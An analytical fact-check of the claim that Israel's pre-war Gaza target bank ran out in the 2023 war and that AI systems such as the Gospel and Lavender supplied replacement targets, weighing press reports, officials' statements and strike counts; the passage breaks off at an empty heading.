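# The claim that Israel's Gaza target bank ran out and AI filled the gap

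## What is a target bank, and why had Israel run out of targets before?

According to a widely repeated claim about the Gaza war that began in October 2023, Israel's military soon used up the list of bombing targets it had prepared before the war, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems then produced new targets fast enough to keep the bombing going.

The "target bank" is the Israel Defense Forces' (IDF) store of places and people that its staff have already researched and approved for attack. The IDF's main opponent in Gaza is Hamas, the Palestinian group that took over the territory in 2007 and led the attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023. The Washington Post, which reported in December 2024 that the bank had run low in the 2023 war, described it as a list of exact coordinates, each tied to a particular tunnel or to one floor of an apartment building. Unit 8200, Israel's signals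 intelligence unit, maintained the list, which covered Hamas and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. The Jerusalem Post (2023), whose reporter visited the bank's headquarters before the war, said it usually contained command centres, lookout posts and places where the groups make or store weapons.

Few armies could keep such a list, because few know where they will fight next. The United States has to prepare for war anywhere, Merriam and Schmitt write in *Israeli Targeting* (2015), while Israel expects to fight in Gaza, southern Lebanon or the West Bank and can gather detailed intelligence on those places years ahead. Merriam and Schmitt are American specialists in the law of war whom the IDF invited to study its methods after the 2014 Gaza war. The IDF's targeting staff entered the 2023 war with several thousand identified targets in Gaza, according to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*.

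### How a target entered the bank

The Washington Post's sources said that adding targets to the bank was slow work. Analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep updating the information afterwards. A senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate each proposed target before it officially entered the bank.

John Merriam, a US Army lawyer, described the legal review in *Inside IDF Targeting* (Articles of War, 2023). Lawyers from the IDF's International Law Department check whether each proposed target is a "military objective", meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. They also look for problems with proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain.

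Attacking a target in the bank still required a separate decision. According to the IDF's (2024) public account of its procedures, an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. The intelligence is also checked again shortly before a strike. The Jerusalem Post gives the example of Jamaa Tahla, the head of Hamas's cyber command, whom Israel killed in May 2021. Israeli intelligence had collected information on him in peacetime, then verified it again close to the day of the strike, including whether civilians had moved into the area.

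### The shortages of 2014 and 2021

A target bank that takes years to build can run out in days. According to The Jerusalem Post, targets dwindled early in past Gaza wars because the IDF hit most of the good ones at once and Hamas moved people and weapons out of the hiding places that Israel knew about. Such moves make some entries in the bank useless even if they are never bombed. An analysis of the 2014 war, The National Interest's *Israel’s Operation Protective Edge*, adds that intelligence collection cannot keep up with a fast bombing campaign, so commanders resort to cruder methods once the prepared targets run out.

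The best-known account of the shortages is *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine published with its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, on 30 November 2023. Intelligence officers who had served in earlier operations told the magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value by attacking 100 to 200 a day. This took three weeks in 2014 and 10 days in 2021. The magazine also asked why the army had still not run out after nearly two months of the war then under way.

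Strike counts from 2014 fit this account, though they do not prove it. *From Cast Lead to Protective Edge*, a study of the Gaza wars from the American research organisation RAND, counts more than 1,700 strikes in the first nine days, or about 190 a day. The rate fell from nearly 250 a day in the first four days to 167 in the next five. A shrinking target list could explain the fall, but so could a deliberate decision to ease off. The bombing also went on well past the third week. By +972 Magazine's figures, the IDF struck between 5,266 and 6,231 targets over the 51 days of the war, or 103 to 122 a day. So the air force still had things to bomb, even if the officers judged that it lacked targets "of military value".

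The evidence is better for 2021, because Israeli officials described the shortage while it was happening. Near the end of the 11-day war in May, Ynetnews' *IDF: Most main targets in Gaza have been hit* reported Military Intelligence officials as saying that the IDF had almost depleted its Gaza target bank. Officers in the directorate's Research Division confirmed that the IDF had already attacked most of the significant targets prepared in advance. They said they were making new ones during the fighting with the help of AI, by cross-referencing sources and looking for anomalies.

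A group of retired American officers heard much the same. Their *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), written for JINSA, a pro-Israel institute in Washington, states that the IDF exhausted "much of the pre-conflict target set" and then generated several hundred more targets in days, a job that could once have taken a year. JINSA attributes this partly to the fighting itself, because Hamas units revealed previously unknown positions as they moved and fired, and sensors on jets, drones and tanks recorded them.

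These three accounts differ on how far the bank was depleted. The phrases "almost depleted" and "much of" describe a bank that ran low, and only +972 Magazine's anonymous sources describe one that ran out. The accounts agree on the order of events. By the military's own description, the prepared targets dwindled in 2021 and AI helped to replace them. Others later gave the same account of 2023.

### The Targets Administrative Division

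By 2021 the IDF had a unit meant to keep it from running out of targets. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, explains that in previous conflicts the air force had hit every target it knew of within a few weeks, so the IDF created the unit to build up a larger stock in advance. English-language sources translate the unit's name in several ways, including Targeting Directorate, Targets Center and, in +972 Magazine, Targets Administrative Division.

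Lieutenant General Aviv Kochavi ordered the targeting unit's creation when he became the IDF's chief of staff in 2019, and its new centre opened that March, according to IsraelDefense's *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* (2019). Israel National News reported at the time that the unit would use data science and machine learning to acquire targets faster on all fronts, and that it had put Gaza first.

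Part of the change was reorganisation. The Jerusalem Post found that targeting staff had worked in scattered offices, and that some passed information to the air force over a special telephone line to be written down by hand. Units sometimes withheld intelligence from one another, which caused targets to be lost. By 2023 the IDF had 200 trained targeting soldiers at one site, with electronic links to the air force. The paper's hosts said the IDF could now double the number of targets in the bank during a new war, whereas in the past it would have run out.

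The most quoted figures on the unit's output come from Kochavi, who gave them after leaving office, in Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says* (2023). He said the IDF used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year. In the May 2021 war, the new "machine" produced 100 in a day, and the IDF attacked half of them. These are the military's own numbers, and nobody outside it has checked them. Two other figures from the military imply a much smaller increase. In November 2022, while still in office, Kochavi said the IDF now produced a year's worth of targets "in a month or two", according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* (2022). The Jerusalem Post reported the other figure, a tenfold rise.

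| Statement | Earlier rate | Later rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, November 2022 (JNS) | One year's output in a year | The same output in one or two months | 6 to 12 times |
| Briefing at the target bank, 2023 (The Jerusalem Post) | 10 targets in 10 days | About 100 targets in 10 days | 10 times |
| Kochavi, 2023 (Ynetnews) | 50 Gaza targets a year | 100 Gaza targets a day | 730 times |

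The first two statements agree, but the third differs greatly from them. One likely reason is that Kochavi compared a quiet year with a day of war, when the enemy exposes itself by moving and shooting. Another is that 50 may have been a low point, since in +972 Magazine's translation of the same interview he said "there were times" when the IDF produced 50 targets a year. The tenfold figure probably better reflects what the reorganisation and the software together achieved in ordinary work.

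Kochavi's word "machine" has also caused some confusion. In the interview he used it for the whole division, with its hundreds of officers and soldiers. The Washington Post quoted the figures as a comparison of output before and after one piece of software, the Gospel, and so credited a program with the work of a large staff. An officer of Unit 8200 gave a lower figure for the software's part in the 2021 war, saying in a talk at Tel Aviv University that the IDF had used data science to hit 450 targets. That would be a little under a third of the roughly 1,500 targets the IDF struck.

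### How the Gospel and Lavender work

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals mainly with buildings and other sites. It starts from a central database of Israel's military intelligence that soldiers call "the pool". According to The Washington Post, the software's data includes intercepted calls and messages, satellite and drone images, signals from sensors on F-35 jets and from seismic monitors in the ground, phone numbers, social media profiles and captured or internal documents. Hundreds of algorithms search this data for patterns. Engineers trained one to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. A former officer said that the tools cut a week of such work to 30 minutes.

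The output is a recommendation, such as the coordinates of a suspected tunnel or launcher. +972 Magazine's sources say it can also identify the private home of a suspected militant. An analyst then vets the recommendation, and if it passes, a senior officer adds it to the target bank. The IDF describes nearly the same process but gives the software a smaller role. It says the Gospel suggests objects worth an analyst's attention, and the analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion before anyone can approve it as a target.

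JINSA reported that the training had a weakness because the IDF had kept no records of rejected targets, meaning places that analysts had decided were not military targets after reviewing the intelligence. Software that sorts sites into targets and non-targets has to be trained on examples of both. Engineers had plenty of data on what a Hamas site looks like but little on innocent buildings that resemble one.

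Lavender deals with people. The journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, described it from the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers; the IDF disputes the description and calls Lavender only a database. On the officers' account it works like this:

1. Engineers give the software data on known members of Hamas's military wing and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.
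2. The software picks out features that these people share. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant is one, and frequent changes of phone or address are others.
3. It looks for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives nearly every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely he or she is to be a militant.
4. Officers choose a score threshold, and the software marks everyone above it as a possible target.

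Errors can enter at the first step. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that it used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Software trained that way will tend to give high scores to other people who communicate like civil defence workers.

The fourth step makes Lavender unlike a target bank, which shrinks with every strike. Lavender ranks a population, so officers who want more names can lower the threshold, though this adds people with weaker links to a militant group. The older procedure had no such threshold. Abraham's sources said that before approving the killing of one person at home, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that he was a senior militant, find his address and contact details, and establish when he was in. That was manageable for a few dozen commanders, but harder for junior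 members because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war.

### The "human bottleneck"

*The Human-Machine Team* made the case for building such systems two years before the war. It was published in English in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.". Abraham and The Washington Post both identify the author as the commander of Unit 8200, and the Post names him as Yossi Sariel. He wrote the book during a sabbatical year at the National Defense University in Washington.

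Sariel argued that an army at war needs new targets every day, and that people cannot read enough intelligence to supply them, however many are assigned to the task. He wrote that this "human bottleneck" occurs both in locating new targets and in deciding whether to approve them. He proposed a "target machine" that would score people on hundreds or thousands of features. Humans would choose the features at first, and the software would later find its own. An army could then have tens of thousands of targets, he wrote, while a human still decided whether to attack each one.

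This appealed to the IDF because it was much faster. The Jerusalem Post's hosts said that building the case against a new target used to take 24 hours and now took three minutes. For 10,000 targets, that would cut the work from 240,000 hours to 500. But three minutes leaves little time to weigh two independent sources. The Jerusalem Post raised the risk of more errors and lower standards, and reported that the IDF believed its standards were higher than ever. Some of Unit 8200's leaders were less sure. Two people told The Washington Post that an audit had found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been.

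Faster software also helps more with the first of Sariel's two points than with the second. By Kochavi's figures, the division already produced twice as many new targets in 2021 as the IDF attacked. If approving each target still required an analyst, a senior officer and a lawyer, the IDF could add to the bank only as fast as those people could work, or as fast as their superiors let them skip steps.

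## Who reported that the target bank ran out in 2023?

None of the five reports people usually cite for the claim says the target bank ran out in the 2023 war. Almost two months into that war, +972 Magazine and The Guardian described shortages in earlier wars. Abraham's later investigation of Lavender quotes an officer whose team ran short of targets in 2023, but he was talking about people the software had scored, not the pre-war bank.

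Only two of the reports say that the bank itself ran low in 2023, and both appeared more than a year after the war began. They are *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), an investigation for The New York Times, and *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), for The Washington Post.

| Report | Date | Wording on the shortage | What ran short |
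|---|---|---|---|
| +972 Magazine | 30 November 2023 | "no targets of military value left" | The bank, in 2014 and 2021 |
| The Guardian | 1 December 2023 | The air force repeatedly ran out "in earlier operations" | The bank, in earlier wars |
| Abraham, for +972 Magazine | 3 April 2024 | "We finished [killing] our targets very quickly" | People with high Lavender scores, in the 2023 war |
| Kingsley, for The New York Times | 26 December 2024 | "raced through much of the list within days" | The pre-war bank, in 2023 |
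| The Washington Post | 29 December 2024 | "the target bank ran low" | The pre-war bank, in 2023 |

### Two articles about earlier wars

The November 2023 article draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, including people from military intelligence and the air force. The sources who described target shortages were referring to 2014 and 2021.

+972 Magazine asked why the army had "not yet run out" of targets in the war then under way, which is nearly the opposite of reporting that it had. By the IDF's count, it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, roughly three times the rate of 2021. At that pace, a stock equal to the 1,500 targets struck in 2021 would have lasted less than four days. The magazine suggested that the answer "may lie in" the Gospel, which the IDF had publicly praised for its speed on 2 November. The link between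 the old shortages and the new software was the magazine's own inference, which it worded cautiously.

The Guardian's article came out a day later and also placed the shortages in earlier operations. It quoted some of the people who had spoken to +972 Magazine, so it is not fully independent confirmation. Both articles are useful on the history of the problem, but they describe both a bank that ran out and a program that makes targets quickly, and a hurried reader can easily assume the two belong to the same war.

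### What the officer "B." said about Lavender

The remark that comes closest to "ran out" in 2023 is from a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., one of six intelligence officers in the April 2024 investigation. All six had served in the war and worked directly with AI targeting tools. B. said, "We finished [killing] our targets very quickly." The magazine added the word in brackets. On its own, the sentence seems to describe an empty target bank.

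In context it describes something else. B. was explaining why the army had automated the work, and had just mentioned days "without targets". The magazine notes that "targets" here meant people whose score was high enough to authorise a strike. On days without them, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". His superiors were shouting at the team to bring more targets.

Most of the people B. had in mind were junior Hamas members, whom the pre-war bank had barely covered because Israel had not routinely tracked them. The timing also suggests that B. was not describing a shortage of targets in that bank. According to Abraham's sources, the army approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand. The shortage B. described probably came later, when, according to Kingsley, the air force had already used up much of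 the bank.

B. said Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number kept changing with "where you set the bar". When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list began to include police officers and civil defence staff, and B. thought it a shame to waste bombs on them. Israel estimated Hamas's membership at about 30,000, according to +972 Magazine. The two figures do not cover quite the same group, because Lavender was also used to find members of Islamic Jihad, but comparing them suggests how loose the definition became. The IDF denies that any such kill list existed.

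According to B., the software listed fewer targets than commanders wanted, and officers made up the difference by accepting weaker evidence. This account complicates the claim that AI filled the gap, but B. is the only source for it.

### The two reports of depletion in 2023

Kingsley's investigation has the broadest sourcing of the five. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. Eleven officers and officials told them that the air force "raced through much of the list within days", which put intelligence officers under intense pressure to find new targets. Five officers said many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day.

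The article does not quantify "much of", and accounts of the bank's size differ widely. Kingsley describes the bank of earlier wars as a database of hundreds of militants and locations. Ynetnews reported several thousand identified targets in Gaza at the start of the 2023 war.

A rough calculation suggests that the bank would have emptied quickly in either case. The IDF said it struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 540 a day. Suppose that the Targets Administrative Division could add 100 a day, the output Kochavi gave for 2021. The bank would then have shrunk by about 440 targets a day:

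- A bank of 900 would have lasted two days.
- A bank of 3,000 would have lasted a week.
- A bank of 5,000 would have lasted 11 or 12 days.

The calculation assumes that every strike used up one entry, which is too simple. Some strikes hit fighters who had just revealed their positions by firing rockets, and those targets were never in the bank. Almost half of the 2,687 were power targets. According to +972 Magazine's sources, this is the IDF's term for high-rises and public buildings that it strikes largely for their effect on society. If the IDF kept those on a separate list, its stock of ordinary military targets fell much more slowly. On the other hand, Hamas's movements made some entries useless before the IDF could bomb them. "Within days" is believable, but nobody outside the IDF can say how many days, or how much of the bank was left.

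The Washington Post obtained documents and interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. It reported that the IDF bombed from its prepared database after 7 October, that "the target bank ran low", and that the IDF then turned to the Gospel to keep up the pace. The paper cites two people familiar with the operation as saying that refilling the bank with AI let the campaign continue uninterrupted. It cites no source for the shortage itself and gives no date or number for it. Its report supports Kingsley's on the main point but adds little detail about the depletion.

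### What Israeli officials said at the time

Ynetnews reported that Military Intelligence officials told reporters during the May 2021 fighting that the bank was almost depleted. The public message was different on 11 October 2023, the fifth day of the war, when The Jerusalem Post quoted an IDF official as saying that many intelligence staff were working with pilots and the "artificial intelligence target bank" to find new targets constantly. The paper added that the colonel in charge of the bank had told it earlier that year that the IDF could now assemble targets faster than it attacked them. If that had still been true in October, the bank would have grown during the war. The colonel's claim may have been accurate for a campaign like that of 2021, when the IDF struck about 136 targets a day, but the IDF probably could not have kept ahead of 540 strikes a day.

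Israeli cabinet ministers had heard a less confident account two days earlier. Ben Daniel (2026) retells the conversation from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an article for +972 Magazine. About 48 hours into the war, Herzi Halevi, then the IDF's chief of staff, told ministers that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings.

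This is the only account that attributes a shortage to a named Israeli official, but it is a second-hand account of a closed meeting. If it is accurate, Halevi could have meant that the bank had never held 5,000 targets, or that fewer than 5,000 remained after the first 1,500 strikes. Even on the second reading, the IDF would have begun the war with fewer than 6,500. By 10 November it said it had attacked 15,000, so more than 8,500 of those must have come from outside the pre-war bank. The true figure is lower if the IDF counted repeat strikes on one place as separate targets, but the gap is probably too wide for that to explain all of it.

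Halevi's reply describes a bank that was too small for the war his government wanted, not an empty one, and Kingsley's reporting suggests the same. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike thousands of militants and sites that had never been a priority in earlier wars, down to the lowest-ranking fighters. A bank built around commanders, arms depots and rocket launchers held few such targets. So part of the shortage arose on the first day, before the IDF had used up its existing targets, because it widened the range of people and places it was willing to attack.

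The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* reported that a senior intelligence official said on 2 November that the IDF was finding and striking 90% of its targets in real time. If this applied to all 11,000 targets struck by then, only about 1,100 came from the prepared bank. That is fewer than Halevi's 1,500 for the first two days, and it would mean that most of a bank of several thousand was never bombed. The official may have been speaking only of the ground invasion, which had begun the week before, or counting old targets as new once analysts had rechecked them. The figure shows that the IDF relied heavily on new targets by November, but not that the old ones had run out.

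### How good is the sourcing?

Almost everyone who described the 2023 shortage did so anonymously because, according to The Washington Post, it is a crime in Israel to describe military technology without government approval. Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether each one could see the whole bank or only their own unit's share of it.

Nobody has published a document that shows how many targets the bank held on any date. Kingsley's team reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers who knew them, but the orders quoted in the article deal with how many civilians a strike could endanger. The article relies on interviews for what it reports about the bank.

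The reports may also share sources. Abraham wrote both +972 investigations. Kingsley credits the magazine with earlier reporting on how officers used Lavender, and The Washington Post credits it with revealing that the tool existed. Few people could describe the bank from the inside, since the Post reports that the IDF's target centre had about 300 staff early in the war. One officer could have spoken to several outlets, so the Times's 11 sources and the Post's two may be fewer than 13 people. Still, 11 sources is a lot for one newspaper to have on a single point, and their account does not depend on anyone else's reporting being right.

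The sources' motives matter less here than for other parts of the story. Two former senior commanders told The Washington Post that the focus on AI was a significant reason Israel failed to foresee the 7 October attack. People with that view might exaggerate how much the army depended on the software, but it is harder to see why they would invent a shortage of prepared targets. Such a shortage had happened before, and the pace of bombing made another likely.

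New testimony appeared in September 2026 in a documentary film, which its directors present in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026). The title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. According to *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (Tech Times UK, 2026), the Guardian produced the film, which draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel as well as earlier reporting. That is many more people than the six officers of 2024, but the journalist and one of the outlets are the same, so the film is not a separate investigation.

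The film set off an argument in Israel over a different claim, that the IDF had approved strikes expected to kill hundreds of people. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *The technology at the centre of the NAZA storm*, a Hebrew article for the news site Ynet, that the IDF firmly rejected this claim. Ben Kimon also noted that most of what the public knew about the IDF's use of AI to find targets had come from foreign media, which may be one reason the fullest accounts of the depletion appeared in American newspapers.

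### How "ran low" became "ran out"

Some retellings kept to the original reports. Arab News quoted Noah Sylvia, a RUSI analyst, on the air force running out of targets, and placed this in 2014 and 2021. Ynetnews' *'Man replaced by machine'*, a summary of the Washington Post investigation, says the bank "began to dwindle", which is, if anything, weaker than "ran low".

Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7* shows how the stronger version of the claim arose. The Israeli newspaper published this summary on the same day as the Times investigation, and wrote that the IDF turned to a new AI system only "after depleting its pre-existing database". This omits the words "much of", so the IDF appears to have used up the whole database. It also changes the order of events. Kingsley wrote that the military burned through much of the database "and adopted"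 an unproven AI system, without saying that one had to finish before the other began. The Times made the mistake easier with its own subheading, "A depleted target bank", which is stronger than the sentence beneath it.

The cabinet conversation also changed in retelling within a day. Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), a report by Turkey's state news agency, summarised Ben Daniel's article on 1 December 2026. Ben Daniel has Halevi say that the army lacks 5,000 approved targets, but in Anadolu's summary he replies that the 1,500 already struck were the approved targets, as if Israel had no others. Anadolu adds that the AI systems came into use after this exchange, but the IDF had already used AI to find targets in the 2021 war.

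## Did AI supply the replacement targets?

AI helped the IDF find new targets in large numbers, probably thousands, but nobody has published the figures needed to work out AI's share. The IDF also gained targets without AI when its leaders changed the rules, on the first day of the war, on whom officers could attack and how many civilians they could put at risk.

### The order of 7 October

The order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 allowed strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. It also raised the number of civilians officers could put at risk in one strike to 20. Kingsley found no precedent for the order in Israeli military history. In earlier Gaza wars, officers often had to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians before they could approve it. Sometimes they could risk five, and only rarely ten or more. The definition of a target also included lookouts, money changers suspected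 of handling Hamas's funds, and tunnel entrances, which were often inside homes. The order made targets of tens of thousands of people whom the bank barely covered.

The higher limit on civilian deaths also made old files usable. +972 Magazine's sources said that the army has files on the vast majority of potential targets in Gaza, including homes, each with an estimate of how many civilians an attack would probably kill. When the limit is five, one source said, officers can act on every file with an estimate of five or less. Raising the limit to 20 therefore lets them also act on every file with an estimate from six to 20, with no new intelligence work. No source says how many files became usable this way.

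B., the senior officer who described Lavender to Abraham, remembered the limit as 15, not 20, for a junior militant in the first week. He said it then dropped to five, which "made it really difficult for us to attack", and later rose again. His figures differ from Kingsley's, but they show how directly the limit controlled the supply of targets.

An order of 8 October also capped the total number of civilians that strikes in Gaza could endanger at 500 a day. The IDF was striking about 540 targets a day at the time, so the cap allowed an average of less than one civilian per target. Officers could not have bombed many occupied homes at that pace without exceeding it. The leadership removed the cap on 10 October.

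### How officers found new targets

Hundreds of intelligence officers at several bases searched for replacement targets. According to Kingsley, a few elite units had time to look for senior commanders, and others concentrated on rocket launch sites and ammunition stores. Most units, especially those in infantry divisions preparing to invade, had very little time to build a much longer list of low-ranking militants. Many officers also had daily quotas to meet.

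The Israeli military started from databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses. Israel controls Gaza's telephone networks, so it could track the phones and listen to calls, but there were too many calls for people to monitor. Software compared each phone's location with its owner's address. When the two roughly matched, it flagged and recorded the owner's calls. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to the recordings to decide whether they had found a wanted militant, though some units used software to transcribe and translate the conversations instead.

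In this method, software searches the databases and a person identifies the target. Comparing a phone's location with an address does not require machine learning, so some of what the reports call AI may be simpler automation. The method depended on accurate databases, and six officers told Kingsley's team that these sometimes contained outdated information.

The IDF could do little with a name on a list until it knew where the person was. Abraham's sources described tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", that followed thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them came home. In the first two weeks, officers entered several thousand names, which covered all of Hamas's special forces unit and anti-tank fighters, and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Officers apparently chose these people by category, not by Lavender score. One source, a fairly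 junior officer, said that he later added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The software made it easy for him to refill the list.

### Lavender's approval and its 37,000 names

According to Abraham's sources, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool until the IDF approved general use of its lists about two weeks into the war. B. recalled attacks in the first week on people Lavender had marked, but it is very unlikely to have been the main source of targets before late October.

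Before the approval, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people and found that Lavender was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. If the same 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people on the list at its peak, Lavender was wrong about 3,700 of them.

The true number could easily be higher. With a sample of 300, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people. The score threshold matters more than this sampling error, because officers lowered it, and a test at one threshold is weak evidence about the people added at a lower one. If Lavender had still been 90% right at its peak, it would have correctly named 33,300 people, but Israel put Hamas's membership at about 30,000. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but only if Lavender had missed almost nobody. Its accuracy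 at the peak was therefore probably below 90%.

The test also did not cover mistakes about who had a phone. B. said most of Lavender's errors arose when a wanted man had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, whom the IDF then bombed at home.

*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, treats the 37,000 names as potential targets that Lavender recommended after Unit 8200 had widened its search. It is unknown how many of these people the IDF attacked. B. said, "We took out thousands of people", and another of Abraham's sources had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. In late November 2023, +972 Magazine reported that the army estimated it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 armed militants by all methods combined. If B. meant the same period, "thousands" must include family members, people who were not fighters,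 or both.

Even so, these accounts are the best evidence that AI supplied replacement targets in bulk, though they differ on whether it supplied enough. C., another of the six officers, said that "the targets never end" because 36,000 more were always waiting, but B. remembered days with no targets. The two may have worked under different thresholds, or C. may have been counting names while B. was counting people he had permission to bomb.

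### Weaker checks

Officers checked many of the replacement targets less thoroughly than the targets they replaced. The Washington Post reported that the IDF had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the outset of the war. An intelligence officer told the Post that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times soldiers had to confirm only that the target was male.

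B. described the same check to Abraham and said he spent 20 seconds on it. According to Kingsley's sources, the check varied between units. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said that in other units an entry in Lavender was enough. The IDF denies that this was its policy. The differences between units suggest that the three investigations did not all rely on the same few people.

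Shorter checks may have raised output as much as the software did. According to the Post, the target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock early in the war, and vetting one recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. Suppose that 100 of them were on duty at any time and did nothing but vet targets, which gives 2,400 hours of work a day:

- At five hours each, they could vet 480 targets a day.
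- At one hour each, they could vet 2,400.
- At three minutes each, they could vet 48,000.

The IDF was striking between 430 and 540 targets a day. With each check taking five hours, the centre could barely have kept up, even if every recommendation had passed. Units elsewhere also vetted targets, so this limit did not apply to the whole army. Still, a fast search adds little when people must spend five hours checking each result.

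Officers also spent less time estimating how many civilians were nearby. Tracing the phones of a building's known residents could take more than an hour. Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley's team that officers instead routinely used a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors. It estimated from phone signals how many residents had left each sector, and officers assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. The estimate was often hours old by the time of the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force targeted a money changer seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

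The 2026 documentary *NAZA* complicates the picture of officers who barely checked their targets. Abraham and Szor write that in hundreds of cases, one of its witnesses knew a family was going about its normal life, with a television on or a baby crying, and then cleared the strike. He had far more information about the people in the house than a 20-second check would give. By his account, knowing more about the civilians did not prevent the attacks.

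In *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion article for The Jewish Chronicle, Zlochin (2026) doubts that the film's witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. This doubt is reasonable when a junior officer describes his commanders' intentions, but it has less force when officers describe checks they carried out themselves.

### What the strike counts can show

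Ben Daniel argues that AI "helped close that gap" between the destruction the government wanted and the targets the army had approved, and notes that the shortage had disappeared within about a month. The evidence offered for this is the IDF's count of targets struck. That count rose much faster than in 2021:

| Period | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 war | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
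| 2023 war, first five days | 2,687 | 5 | 537 |
| 2023 war, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The IDF classed 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets as power targets. It struck only nine power targets in the entire 2021 war. A former intelligence official told +972 Magazine that every building in Gaza has some connection with Hamas, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target can. If he was right, the IDF could have chosen almost half of its early targets with little intelligence work of any kind.

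The output known from 2021 is far too small to account for the later weeks. At Kochavi's 100 new targets a day, 35 days would yield 3,500, less than a quarter of the 15,000. Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, gave a lower estimate. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel 2023), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, quotes him as saying that a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. He thought that the Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. That is at least 50 times faster, but it would yield only about 600 to 700 targets in 35 days, less than 5% of the 15,000.

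So either AI produced far more targets in 2023 than these estimates suggest, or most of the targets came from elsewhere. Higher output is plausible, because the order of 7 October added tens of thousands of people for the software to find. But ground troops also found many targets. An IDF (2023) update of 17 November lists more than 16,000 "strategic targets" attacked in Gaza and more than 5,000 targets attacked in "combined activity", which probably means ground troops working with the air force and navy. It is unclear from the update whether the first number includes the second. Combined activity accounts for nearly a third of the total if it does, and about a quarter if it doesn't.

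Lappin (2023), in *Israel Has Struck More Than 15,000 Terror Targets*, quotes a military statement that fits this reading, in which aircraft and ships struck hundreds of targets "guided by intelligence and infantry". But Brumfiel reported that the IDF also sent new targets to ground commanders through a phone app called Pillar of Fire, so some of the 5,000 may have started as software recommendations.

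The total proves little, because the IDF could have come close to it with no increase in AI output since 2021. Halevi's reported remark to ministers implies a pre-war bank of fewer than 6,500 targets. Adding 3,500 new targets at the 2021 rate and 5,000 from combined activity to a bank of 6,500 gives 15,000, which matches the total. The exact match is a coincidence. It depends on rounded figures, on the IDF striking every target in the bank, and on ground troops finding all of their 5,000 without software. Any repeat strikes in the count would make the total easier to reach.

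Brumfiel wrote in December 2023 that it was unclear how many of the Gospel's targets the IDF had acted on, although the IDF credited the software with helping it bomb 12,000 targets. Nobody has since published a breakdown of the targets by source. Ben Daniel also makes the stronger claim that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. The testimony about Lavender gives this claim some support, but the strike count does not.

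### AI in the pre-war bank

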